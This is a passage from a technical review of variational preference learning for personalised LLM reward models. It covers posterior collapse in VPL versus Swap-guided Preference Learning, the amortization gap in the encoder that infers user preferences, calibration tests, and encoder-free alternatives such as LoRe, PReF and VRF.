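| Two types | GPT-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% |
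| Two types | Llama-2-7B (one run) | 47.17% | 76.41% |
| Four types | GPT-2 | 53.48% | 61.49% |

The filter on the two-type data keeps only pairs that the two users label oppositely, so any shared reward, including the baseline's, is right about half the time. VPL's 25-point gain therefore measures the latent's benefit on pairs selected for disagreement, and the gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions. VPL probably had little left to gain on these pairs, since an ordinary reward model trained on the honesty user alone reached only about 77%.

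With four types the gain fell to 8 points. One reason may be that two or three types can agree on a pair in the context, so eight such pairs may not be enough to distinguish the types.

These models used their latents. Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a trained model's contexts. VPL still beat the baseline with a quarter of the labels flipped, but did no better than the baseline with half flipped. Flipping half the labels at random removes all information about the user's choices but leaves the prompts and answers in place, so VPL's advantage must have come from the choices.

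However, the task was easier than inferring a user's taste from choices between arbitrary pairs. All contexts came from a fixed survey of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2. In the two-type data the users disagree on every survey pair, so the encoder could memorise which answer each type picks. Poddar and colleagues list the fixed survey as a limitation.

### Kim and Kim's measurements

Kim and Kim trained VPL on two newer base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three KL weights and three random seeds per setting. The table gives VPL's average accuracy, with the share of active units in parentheses.

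| Data and model | β = 0.0000003 | β = 0.000003 | β = 0.00003 | User-blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | 62.04% (0%) | 62.37% (88%) | 62.29% (14%) | 62.25% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.46% (0%) | 62.66% (91%) | 62.54% (91%) | 62.59% |
| Four types, 3B | 56.91% (0%) | 57.03% (0%) | 57.00% (0%) | 57.07% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.25% (0%) | 57.14% (0%) | 57.18% (0%) | 57.40% |

With four types, VPL had no active units in any setting and was about as accurate as the baseline. Kim and Kim state in their conference slides that VPL collapsed at every KL weight they tested, but this is true only of the four-type data.

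Two further tests support the diagnosis. The prior-replacement test, described earlier, substitutes random noise ε for z and tracks the difference in log-likelihood:

$$\log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z) - \log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, \varepsilon)$$

For VPL this difference stayed negligible throughout training, so the decoder did not use z. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal early on, then drifted towards zero, where they match the prior.

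A large difference would have been harder to interpret. When β is tiny, the encoder's outputs may lie far from the prior, and random noise could then disrupt the decoder's output simply because it differs from the latents seen in training. Replacing a user's latent with another user's would avoid this problem.

In the swap test, Kim and Kim exchanged the chosen and rejected answers in every pair in a user's context and ran the encoder again. If the output stays the same, it does not depend on which answers the user chose, although it may still depend on what the answers are about. On Pets, swapping reversed the sign of the 3B model's mean and left its variance roughly unchanged. With the 8B model, by the end of training, swapping changed neither the mean nor the variance.

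The 8B result is puzzling because VPL with that model still scored 75.33% on Pets, against 60.74% for the baseline. An encoder that ignores the choices cannot distinguish a dog person from a cat person. The swap test may have used a different run from those behind the accuracy figure. Alternatively, one type of user may have been more common in the data, as Poddar and colleagues report for their own data. A model that always predicted the preference of a large majority could then beat a poorly fitted baseline without using z.

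### Why the two papers disagree

The baseline scores show that the two papers did not use equivalent data. The user-blind baseline scored about 50% on Poddar and colleagues' two-type data, as the filter guarantees, but about 62% on Kim and Kim's. A better language model cannot explain the difference, because no shared reward can beat 50% when two equally common users give opposite labels to every pair.

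The likely explanation is that Kim and Kim's data include pairs on which the users agree. Kim and Kim don't describe filtering out such pairs. Their training set has 27,818 examples per type in both the two-type and four-type versions, whereas Poddar and colleagues' filters left different numbers of examples for two types than for four.

The baseline's accuracy also gives a rough estimate of how many pairs the users agreed on. Let $a$ be the share of such pairs and $A$ the baseline's accuracy on them. If every test pair appears once for each type, then

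$$\text{baseline accuracy} = aA + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)$$

Even if the baseline were perfect on the agreed pairs, their share of the data, $a$, would have to be about 25% to give an overall accuracy of 62.5%. If its accuracy on those pairs, $A$, were 77%, $a$ would be about 46%. These estimates are inferred from published accuracies. The same calculation does not apply to the four-type data, where a shared reward can exceed 50% accuracy on pairs where the types disagree by matching the preference of most types.

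Pairs on which the types agree weaken the training signal, because the latent does not improve predictions on them and they do not help identify the type from a context. But if about half the pairs were still contested, a context of eight pairs would usually contain several informative ones. I would then expect the agreed pairs to slow learning rather than prevent it, so they are probably only part of the explanation.

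Another difference is that Poddar and colleagues set β to 0 on UltraFeedback-P, while Kim and Kim always used a small positive weight. Kim and Kim also had about seven times as many examples per type in the two-type version, and used newer base models. Model size alone is unlikely to be the cause, since VPL worked on the filtered data with Llama-2-7B. Neither paper includes a run with a Llama-3 model on the filtered pairs or GPT-2 on Kim and Kim's, either of which would help to separate these factors.

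### Active units without better predictions

On the two-type data, the 8B model had 91% active units at β = 0.000003, so its latent had not collapsed by the usual measure, but the model predicted choices only 0.07 points more accurately than the baseline. Kim and Kim's other experiments also show that active units and accuracy are only loosely related. In the table, SPL (Swap-guided Preference Learning) is their repaired version of VPL.

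| Model | Data | Active units | Accuracy gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, 8B | Two types | 91% | 0.07 points |
| VPL, 3B | Two types | 88% | 0.12 points |
| VPL, 3B, two to four pairs per context | Four types | 31% | −0.02 points |
| SPL without its swap-guided loss, 3B | Four types | 79% | 1.46 points |
| SPL, 3B | Four types | 82% | 4.49 points |
| SPL, 8B | Two types | 97% | 1.12 points |

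A likely explanation is that the encoder's means vary with the text of the context pairs. A user who answered questions about cooking and another who answered questions about tax law would get different latents even if their tastes were identical. At these KL weights, the loss barely penalises such variation. If 91% of 1,024 dimensions have a variance just above the threshold of 0.005, their means contribute about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, which adds 0.000007 nats to the loss after multiplication by β. A swap test on this model would show whether its active dimensions respond to the user's choices, but Kim and Kim report that test only for Pets.

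The collapse at the smallest KL weight is harder to explain, because a heavier penalty should make collapse more likely. On the two-type data, VPL had no active units at β = 0.0000003, but about 90% were active at ten times that weight. This happened with both base models and all three seeds.

The training schedule makes it even less plausible that the penalty caused the collapse. Kim and Kim multiplied β by a factor that cycled between 0 and 1 every 10,000 steps. With 55,636 examples, a batch size of 64 and two passes through the data, training takes about 1,700 updates. If a step is one update, training ended well within the first cycle, and the penalty's weight was mostly below its nominal value.

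The optimiser may partly explain this. Once the decoder stops responding to z, the KL term is the encoder's only training signal apart from slight weight decay. Kim and Kim used AdamW, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, so even a very weak penalty could then move the encoder to the prior. This is conjecture, and it would not explain why the encoder stayed active at larger KL weights. A run at β = 0 would show whether the KL term contributes.

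### How Swap-guided Preference Learning works

SPL changes the training objective, the encoder and the decoder. The new term in the objective builds on the pattern that Kim and Kim saw when VPL worked on Pets. For each user they construct a fictitious opposite, with every choice reversed, and add a loss that pushes the two latents apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

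Here μ is the encoder's mean, ℓ is its log-variance, and the cosine measures whether two vectors point the same way. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that ignores the choices gives identical means, so the first term is at its maximum of 1.

The loss does not specify what the latent should represent. An encoder could fully satisfy the condition on the means by averaging the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings and projecting the average onto a random direction. Its output would depend on the choices, but not necessarily on the feature of those choices that distinguishes one type of user from another.

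The change to the encoder starts from an inverse autoregressive flow, which turns a Gaussian sample into a sample from a more complicated distribution, such as one with several peaks. Each step rescales the sample and shifts it:

$$z_k = m_k(z_{k-1}, c) + s_k(z_{k-1}, c) \odot z_{k-1}$$

The vector c is an extra output of the encoder, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors dimension by dimension. The shift $m_k$ and scale $s_k$ for each dimension depend only on the dimensions before it, which keeps the probability density easy to compute.

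Kim and Kim's preferential version computes c for both the original and the swapped context, then splits it into two parts:

$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c_{\text{swap}})$$

Only $c_d$ enters the shift and only $c_s$ enters the scale. If the encoder ignores the choices, $c_d$ is exactly zero, so anything that reaches the shift through $c_d$ must come from the choices. Kim and Kim prove that the upper bound on the preferential flow's departures from mirror symmetry is at least as tight as the bound for a standard flow, though this does not prove that the departures themselves are smaller. In practice, replacing the preferential flow with a standard one lowered the 8B model's accuracy on four types from 62.21% to 60.56%.

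SPL's decoder uses what Kim and Kim call adaptive latent conditioning. VPL appends z to the answer's embedding, whereas SPL uses z to rescale and shift each of the embedding's dimensions. Rescaling lets z change how much a feature of the answer affects the reward, and therefore change the difference between two answers' rewards.

To see which parts matter, Kim and Kim trained the 8B model on four types with different combinations:

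| Swap-guided loss | Preferential flow | Adaptive conditioning | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 57.18% | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 56.95% | 0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56.87% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | 59.10% | 11% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.14% | 94% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 62.08% | 93% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 62.21% | 96% |

Every version without the flow collapsed. The flow also needs one of the other two components, but adding both is barely better than adding one. The swap-guided loss, after which the method is named, adds only 0.13 points when the other two components are present. It matters more for the 3B model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%.

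Adaptive conditioning helped when labels were noisy. Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the preference pairs in the four-type data, and the 3B model reached 61.41% with adaptive conditioning. Without it, the model reached 58.08%, although 80% of its units were active.

With four types, SPL improves on the baseline by four to five points. The gain shrinks to 1.2 points when each context has only two to four pairs. With two types and full contexts, it is about one point. Kim and Kim do not report how well a model would do if it were given each user's true type, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement SPL achieves. If the 77% that Poddar and colleagues reached on a single user were a fair guide, one point on the two-type data would be a small part of the possible improvement.

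### Is a reversed user a mirrored user?

SPL assumes that reversing all of a person's choices should reverse the sign of their latent. This is right if people differ in everything the reward measures. For example, if the reward is $z \cdot f(y)$, where $f(y)$ describes the features of an answer, replacing $z$ with $-z$ reverses every preference.

Most people also have preferences in common, and the reward then has a shared part:

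$$r(y, z) = r_0(y) + z \cdot f(y)$$

Replacing z with −z changes the sign of only the second term. Suppose everyone prefers correct answers, so $r_0$ is +2 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, and $f$ is +1 for a detailed answer and −1 for a brief one. A user with z = 1 gives a correct brief answer a reward of 1 and a wrong detailed answer a reward of −1. If every choice were reversed, this user would prefer the wrong answer. But at z = −1 the rewards are 3 and −3, which represents a user who likes brevity and still wants correct answers.

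On Pets the assumption holds by construction, at least in the contexts, which contain only dog–cat pairs, so reversing a dog person's choices gives exactly those of a cat person. The same would be true of Poddar and colleagues' filtered two-type data. The assumption fails when the data include pairs on which users agree. It also fails with four user types, because reversing the choices of a user who values helpfulness gives those of someone who prefers unhelpful answers, and the data contain no such user.

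In practice, the error may do little harm. Nobody in the data has the reversed preferences, so the decoder never has to predict choices based on them. An encoder that satisfies the mirror condition can still give different latents to real users with different tastes, and the decoder can learn to use them. It is risky, however, to treat a mirrored latent as the opposite of a real user's preferences, because SPL's training does not check the reward at that point.

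### Other variants from 2026

Jabin Koo and colleagues also report posterior collapse, in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. They use federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Half of their simulated clients have only comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half have only comparisons about harmlessness.

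The method replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' posteriors. The weights come from a differentiable approximation to a discrete choice, but the latent z remains continuous. Another loss term pulls each client's latent towards one of two learned reference points. For one small base model, the method also uses a version of the weaker-decoder remedy, dropping the language model's own prediction half the time during training so that the signal has to come from z.

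The evidence for collapse is a set of two-dimensional plots of the latents, where the two groups of clients overlap under an ordinary Gaussian prior and separate under the new method. Koo and colleagues do not report the number of active units or a prior-replacement test. The added loss directly trains the latents to form two clusters, so the separation is weaker evidence than it looks.

Their own results suggest that the supposedly collapsed model was using its latent. With ten clients and the smaller base model, its answers won 62% of comparisons on helpfulness, against 49% for the better of two systems without a user latent. In a separate experiment, its helpfulness score fell from 56% for clients seen in training to 49% for new ones, close to the scores of the systems without a latent. Complete collapse would give both groups the same uninformative latent, so this drop looks more like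 a latent that works for familiar clients but fails to generalise. The evidence is weak, though, because each evaluation used at most 30 samples, and the standard error for a score near 50% is then about nine points.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) applies VPL to robot control, using it to learn a set of skills from simulated users who have different goals but all want to avoid unsafe actions. A second policy then solves new tasks by choosing a value of z at each step. Across six environments, this method achieved 93% of the task performance of a system with access to the true safety reward, and had about 3% as many safety violations as a policy trained on the task alone. The main results don't directly measure collapse, but if z had no effect, every choice of z would produce the same behaviour, and the second policy could not have adapted to tasks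 with different goals.

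## The amortization gap: errors of the network that infers preferences

A model can pass every test for posterior collapse and still infer an inaccurate latent for individual users. Active units and average accuracy are measured across a population, but the reward predicted for one person depends on the latent that the encoder infers from that person's few choices. Ordinary training and evaluation never compare that latent with what those choices imply.

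### Where the error comes from

Let q be the encoder's output for one user, and let q* be the best distribution of the same type, usually a Gaussian, that separate optimisation could find for that user. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total error as follows:

$$\underbrace{\log p(D) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\log p(D) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

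The inference gap equals the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior, and it has two parts. The approximation gap arises because a Gaussian cannot match every posterior. For example, if someone's choices fit either a taste for short answers or a taste for informal ones, the posterior may have two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. The amortization gap is the rest of the inference gap, and it arises from using one shared network to infer everyone's preferences.

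Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on images. For each image, they started from the prior and adjusted the mean and variance until the ELBO stopped improving. The table gives their results in nats for models with Gaussian encoders.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

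On the harder datasets, the shared network caused more of the error than the Gaussian shape did. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST to 3.09 nats.

Such measurements can understate how much harm a poor encoder does, because the decoder adapts to the encoder during training. Cremer and colleagues also trained an MNIST model with a more flexible family of distributions and then fitted Gaussians to its posteriors. The best Gaussians fell about 25 nats short, compared with 1.4 for the model trained with Gaussians from the start, which had evidently learned posteriors that Gaussians could match. A reward decoder may likewise stop using differences between users that its encoder fails to infer, a milder version of the lagging-encoder account of collapse. Measuring the gap after training, with the decoder fixed, would not capture this loss.

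New users add a further problem, since the encoder may have overfitted the people in the training data. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, define the generalisation gap as

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(z \mid D)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q^* \,\|\, p(z \mid D)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the whole population. This is the amortization gap again, for an encoder that they assume to be optimal on its training data. To estimate it on MNIST, they froze the decoder and fitted a new encoder to the test images. With the original encoder, the test score got worse as training went on. With the refitted one it stayed almost level, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder.

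### Four choices and one weight

Suppose the latent is a single weight w on one attribute, such as detail, with a standard Gaussian prior. In each pair, one answer is detailed, the other is not, and they are otherwise equally good. The user then picks the detailed answer with probability $\sigma(w)$. After four choices that all favour detail, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-w^2/2}\,\sigma(w)^4$. Its peak is where

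$$4\,\big(1 - \sigma(w)\big) = w$$

which gives w ≈ 1.04. The curvature at the peak implies a variance of $1/\big(1 + 4\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))\big) \approx 0.56$. At w = 1.04, the model gives the detailed answer a 74% chance of winning the next comparison.

Now suppose the encoder returns a mean of 0.3 with the same variance, so that the prediction falls to 57%. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

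$$\frac{(1.04 - 0.3)^2}{2 \times 0.56} \approx 0.49 \text{ nats}$$

This treats the posterior as Gaussian. The true posterior is slightly skewed, and the encoder's actual loss in ELBO is about 0.56 nats.

Some pull towards zero is correct. Without the prior, four unanimous choices would have no best-fitting weight, because a larger w always makes them more probable. The prior brings the estimate down to 1.04, and only the further drop to 0.3 is the encoder's error.

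Accuracy on such pairs would not reveal the mistake, since both weights are positive and so predict that the user picks the detailed answer. The mistake can change the prediction when the brief answer is better in other respects. If that advantage totals 0.6 points, a weight of 1.04 gives a 61% probability that the user picks the detailed answer, while a weight of 0.3 makes the brief one more likely.

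### When a shared encoder can match separate fits

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked when a shared network can do as well as a separate fit for every case. It cannot do better, because separate fits can reproduce anything that the network outputs. They proved that, in general, it can do equally well only in a simple hierarchical model, which has the form

$$p(\theta) \prod_n p(z_n \mid \theta)\; p(D_n \mid z_n, \theta)$$

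All users share the parameters θ. User $n$ has a latent $z_n$ and makes choices $D_n$, which depend only on $z_n$ and θ.

The usual design for user latents has this form, so a sufficiently flexible encoder could in principle close the gap. The encoder need not grow with the number of users. In one linear example, Margossian and Blei show that three learned parameters are enough for any number of observations. In some of their experiments, though, the shared encoder's performance varied much more across random seeds than that of separate fits.

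The encoder must also receive all the choices the posterior depends on. If a user has labelled fifty pairs and the encoder receives only eight, a separate fit to all fifty can do better, however good the network is.

The theorem also implies that the gap can't be closed in some models of changing preferences. In a hidden Markov model, each latent depends on the one before it, and Margossian and Blei show that the gap remains even when the network also reads neighbouring observations. A reward model would have this structure if a person's taste drifted between sessions and the encoder inferred each session's latent separately. Treating the person's whole history as one case, with one large latent for all sessions, should restore the simple hierarchical form.

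### Who gets the wrong latent

Training minimises the average loss over users, so an encoder with limited capacity or data does best by fitting common preferences well. As a result, a user with rare preferences may get a latent that suits a more typical user.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, prove a version of this for encoders that receive noisy inputs during training. If the network has unlimited capacity and the exact posteriors belong to the chosen family of distributions, its best output for one case is a weighted average of the parameters that suit that case and its neighbours, with nearer neighbours counting for more. For Gaussians with equal variances, the network averages the means. If nine-tenths of the averaging weight for the user whose four choices imply a weight of 1.04 falls on users with similar-looking contexts whose posteriors centre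 on 0.2, the encoder returns 0.28. The theorem does not cover ordinary training, but any network whose output changes smoothly with its input probably behaves similarly.

Such errors barely affect average accuracy. Suppose 5% of users have a rare preference and bad inference cuts accuracy on their disputed pairs from 75% to 55%. If a fifth of all pairs are disputed, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which variation between training runs can easily hide.

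The network may also misjudge the preferences of people who ask unusual questions. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, study a related technique, in which a network learns from simulated data to infer a simulator's parameters. When the real observation lies where the training data are sparse, the network has to extrapolate, and they warn that the resulting posteriors are often overconfident or misleading. A reward model trained mostly on programming contexts would have to extrapolate in the same way for a user who labels only pairs about poetry.

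When a user has labelled only a few pairs, the correct posterior is wide, so the encoder's variance matters as much as its mean. An encoder trained on eight pairs per user may return too narrow a distribution for someone who has labelled two.

Cremer and colleagues reduced the gap on training images by using larger encoders, but this may not work on new cases. Shu and colleagues found that making the encoder smoother, which restricts it, improved the likelihood of test data on all three of their image datasets. It also reduced the inference gap on two of them, including MNIST, where the gap fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats. On the third, the gap rose slightly, from 12.0 to 12.6 nats.

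### The nearest measurements

The reward-model papers discussed here report accuracy as their main result, which doesn't separate the encoder's errors from the decoder's. The closest measurements of the encoder's share of the error come from other models.

Educational testing offers the best parallel. In item response theory, the probability that person i answers question j correctly is

$$\sigma(k_j a_i + d_j)$$

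where $a_i$ is the person's ability, $d_j$ reflects how easy the question is and $k_j$ measures how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates. A reward of the form $r_0(y) + z f(y)$ gives the same formula for choices. Ability corresponds to the user latent, $k_j$ to the difference in the attribute between the two answers, and $d_j$ to the difference in the reward that everybody shares.

Wu, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference*, trained such models both with a shared encoder and with a separate posterior for each person. In simulations, the separate posteriors were clearly worse at predicting held-out answers, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also took 2 to 15 times as long on five real datasets. Separate inference for each person is therefore not automatically better. However, the comparison changed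 how the whole model was trained, including the question parameters, so it does not show what would happen if someone trained a model with an encoder, froze it, and then refined one person's latent.

Wu and colleagues also found that an encoder infers poorly when it is trained for too few steps. With 100 simulated people, the correlation between inferred and true ability was 0.58 after 100 passes through the data and 0.95 after 1,000. An encoder trained on preference data from few annotators could have the same problem.

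How the encoder combines a person's answers matters too. Wu and colleagues turned each answer into a Gaussian over ability and multiplied the Gaussians together. Their precisions (inverse variances) add, so consistent evidence narrows the combined Gaussian. This method predicted missing answers 1 to 3 points more accurately than averaging. An attention-based encoder did more than 10 points worse than the other designs on two datasets, though Wu and colleagues say this needs further investigation. VPL combines a user's pairs with self-attention, so the comparison would be worth repeating with VPL.

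Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, explains part of the problem with averaging. Neural processes infer an unknown function from a few observed points, often by computing features of each point and averaging them. In the one-dimensional version of Young's model, the exact posterior precision is

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_d^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)^2$$

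where $w(x_i)$ is the feature of point i and $\sigma_d^2$ is the noise variance. The precision depends on the squares of the features, which their average does not determine. Two points with features +a and −a average to zero whatever a is. In Young's example, one such pair of points implies a posterior variance of 0.30 and another implies 0.94, but a network that sees only the average must return the same variance for both.

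The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and in one dimension it approaches 1/(8n) nats. Averaging the products of features as well makes it shrink roughly as 1/n². With three features and 100 points, Young measured a gap of 0.0052 nats when averaging only the features and 0.0005 when averaging their products too. If the one-dimensional formula held for a context of eight pairs, the gap would be about 0.016 nats, which is small compared with the 0.49 in the example above. Young's analysis assumes numerical observations with Gaussian noise, so it is only a rough guide to data made up of choices, but it suggests that averaging alone would not cause a large error in a latent with few dimensions.

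A reward model gives similar evidence about pooling. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes VRF, which multiplies together Gaussians, one for each labelled pair, as Wu and colleagues do. Replacing the product with an average lowered VRF's accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks.

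### Measuring the gap in a reward model

A direct measurement needs no retraining of the reward model:

1. Freeze the reward decoder, and split each held-out user's choices into a context and a test set.
2. Run the encoder on the context, and compute the ELBO of its output. The likelihood should include every choice in the context, with one KL penalty at β = 1.
3. Starting from that output, adjust the mean and variance by gradient ascent until the ELBO stops improving. Repeat from the prior, in case the first run ends at a local optimum.
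4. Record the increase in the ELBO, which is that user's amortization gap. Then compare how well the old and new latents predict the test choices.

This would take little compute for VPL, because the latent enters after the language model has processed the answer. The language model therefore needs to run only once per answer, and each optimisation step involves only the small network that computes the reward.

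The test choices matter because a higher ELBO shows improvement only under the model's assumptions. If test predictions improve too, the encoder was losing information about the user. If they don't, the decoder or the prior may describe this user badly, which better inference cannot fix. Averages hide the results for the users most at risk, so evaluations should report results separately by the number of choices, the type of questions and how common the user's preferences are.

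VPL's objective differs from the textbook ELBO, so even a perfectly trained encoder would not return the posterior for the context. Part of the measured gap would therefore come from the objective rather than from sharing a network. To separate the two sources, one could freeze the decoder and train a second encoder on the textbook ELBO, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their test images.

If a model was trained with β at zero, measuring its latents against a standard Gaussian prior could penalise good ones. A prior fitted to the encoder's outputs for the training users would be fairer.

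### Testing the stated uncertainty

An encoder can get the mean about right and still return the wrong variance. Simulation-based calibration tests for this using artificial users whose latents are known. The tester draws z from the prior, simulates choices on real pairs with the reward decoder, and runs the encoder on those choices. The tester then draws, say, 99 samples from the encoder's output and counts how many fall below the true z.

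If the encoder's output is the exact posterior, the true z is statistically indistinguishable from the samples, so every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common over many simulated users. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean the encoder's distributions are too narrow. Too many in the middle mean they are too wide, and a slope in the histogram of counts means they are shifted to one side.

In the four-choice example, the encoder's Gaussian has a 90% interval from about −0.94 to 1.54. Among simulated users who make those four choices, only 72% have a true weight in that range. The variance is almost right, but the mean is wrong, so the interval is overconfident.

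The individual dimensions of a 1,024-dimensional latent may mean nothing, but the same counts work for any number computed from z, such as the difference in reward between two particular answers.

An encoder that always returns the prior passes the test, because the true z and the samples then come from the same distribution. The test therefore has to be used with a separate test for collapse. It also cannot show whether real users resemble the simulated ones.

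When breaking down the results, it is valid to group simulated users by features of the encoder's input, such as the number of choices or the topics of the pairs, but not by their true latent w. Even the exact posterior underestimates w on average for users with an unusually high w, because it correctly assigns extreme values low probability until there is strong evidence for them.

### Refining the encoder's output

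The most direct remedy is the same optimisation used to measure the gap. The encoder can supply a starting point, which is then refined iteratively for each case. Kim and colleagues describe this method, called semi-amortized inference, in their tutorial. In the four-choice example, the slope of the ELBO at the encoder's mean of 0.3 is about 1.43. One gradient step of size 0.5 moves the mean to 1.02, close to the right answer.

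Real latents have many dimensions and will usually need more steps. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) notes that optimising the distribution for every sample takes a lot of computation. This is a serious drawback during training, when the model processes each user many times, but a smaller one when a new user signs up and needs a single latent.

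Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, train a network to make the updates. At each step it receives the current mean and variance and the gradient of the ELBO, and it outputs a better mean and variance:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = f_t\big(\nabla_\lambda \mathrm{ELBO},\, \lambda_t\big)$$

where λ stands for the mean and variance together. The network learns how far to move, which a conventional optimiser needs someone to tune. Marino and colleagues report better results than with standard encoders on several image and text datasets. The updates still come from a shared network, but the gradient tells it how badly the current estimate fits this particular case.

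How well refinement works depends on the objective it optimizes. At β = 0, for example, four unanimous choices would push the weight up without limit, and the refined latent could land in a region where the decoder was never trained.

Zhang and colleagues improve the encoder instead, by training it on equal parts real data and data generated by the model. In a reward model, this would mean drawing latents from the prior and simulating choices on real pairs. Simulating users requires no new human data, so designers could include many with rare combinations of preferences, if the decoder can represent them.

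### Reward models without an encoder

Another group of systems has no encoder. LoRe and PReF, both from 2025, build each user's reward from K reward functions that everybody shares. In Lee and colleagues' notation,

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

where $\phi_k$ might reward conciseness or formality and $w_{u,k}$ is the weight that user u gives it. For a new user, the system freezes the shared functions and fits only the weights to that person's choices. With a Bradley–Terry likelihood this problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a bad local solution. There is no amortization gap, because no network predicts the weights.

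Lee and colleagues object that these systems estimate each user separately, although most users have little data and many share similar tastes, and that they give single estimates without a measure of uncertainty. Their system, VRF, learns several reward functions shared across users, each with its own reference distribution. An encoder places each user in the same space as these distributions, and the closer the user lies to a distribution, the more weight its reward function gets. The table gives their results on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users. "Seen" users appeared in the training data.

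| System | Source of the user's weights or latent | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind baseline | None | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | Encoder | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| LoRe | Separate fit | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | Separate fit | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | Encoder with shared reference distributions | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF's 13-point drop supports the objection. Its weights suit the users in the training data, but it does worse than the user-blind baseline on new users. LoRe also fits users separately and loses less than a point, so separate fitting alone does not explain PReF's result. VPL does no worse on unseen users than on seen ones, so its four-point deficit against the baseline must have some cause other than poor generalisation to new users.

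The objection applies more to fitting without a prior than to fitting each user separately. LoRe and PReF already share their reward functions across users, but a separate fit lacks information about which weights are common. A prior estimated from the training users would supply it. The choice of prior matters, however. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's learned prior with a standard Gaussian, overall accuracy on this benchmark fell from 95.3% to 91.7%. Removing the KL penalty lowered it less, to 93.3%.

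Separate fits also take longer. Lee and colleagues report 83 to 114 milliseconds per user for the systems that use gradient steps, against 0.2 for VPL and 0.6 for VRF, not counting the language model's own computation. A tenth of a second hardly matters for one person, but a million users would take over 30 hours with PReF and under 10 minutes with VRF.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, avoid both the encoder for users and the gradient steps. Their method, Preference-PCA, is for simulated driving and robot tasks. It represents each recorded behaviour as a vector, subtracts the rejected vector from the chosen one in every comparison, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. Each direction $w_i$ serves as a possible preference, as does its opposite. A new user's weight on direction i is

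$$k_i \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(w_i \cdot \Delta_m\big)\Big)$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors in the user's m-th choice.

The weights do not become more decisive as the user makes more choices, because the formula averages over choices instead of adding them up. A direction that gives each choice a probability of 90% gets 1.8 times the weight of one that gives 50%, whether the user has made one choice or thirty. Under Bayes's rule with equal prior weights, the ratio would be about 357 after ten choices. The method may work anyway because opposite directions that explain the choices equally well cancel out.

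Kalra and colleagues tested Preference-PCA and VPL on users whose goals were missing from the training data, given 30 choices from each user. In the driving task, Preference-PCA predicted 81% of further choices correctly when trained with annotators' identities and 78% without them, compared with 43% for VPL. In a task where a robot arm reaches for one of several targets, the corresponding figures were 100%, 94% and 42%.

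These results look like a very large generalisation gap in VPL's encoder, but they don't rule out other causes. VPL also did slightly worse than a single shared reward on users whose goals were in the training data, and Kalra and colleagues report that its latent collapsed in some of their tasks. A collapsed model gives a new user the reward it learned across all users, which can be worse than guessing for someone whose goal conflicts with everyone else's. VPL's scores on the new users also had standard deviations of more than 30 points. Refitting the latent for each new user with the decoder frozen would show how much of the failure came from the encoder.

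## Why predicting choices well does not guarantee a good representation

A latent can carry plenty of information, and the encoder can infer it accurately, even if it represents something other than what the user wants. The argument is that training permits this because the objective rewards predicting choices, many different latents predict those choices about equally well, and nothing in the objective favours the latent that represents the intended preference. Each premise is roughly right but needs qualification.

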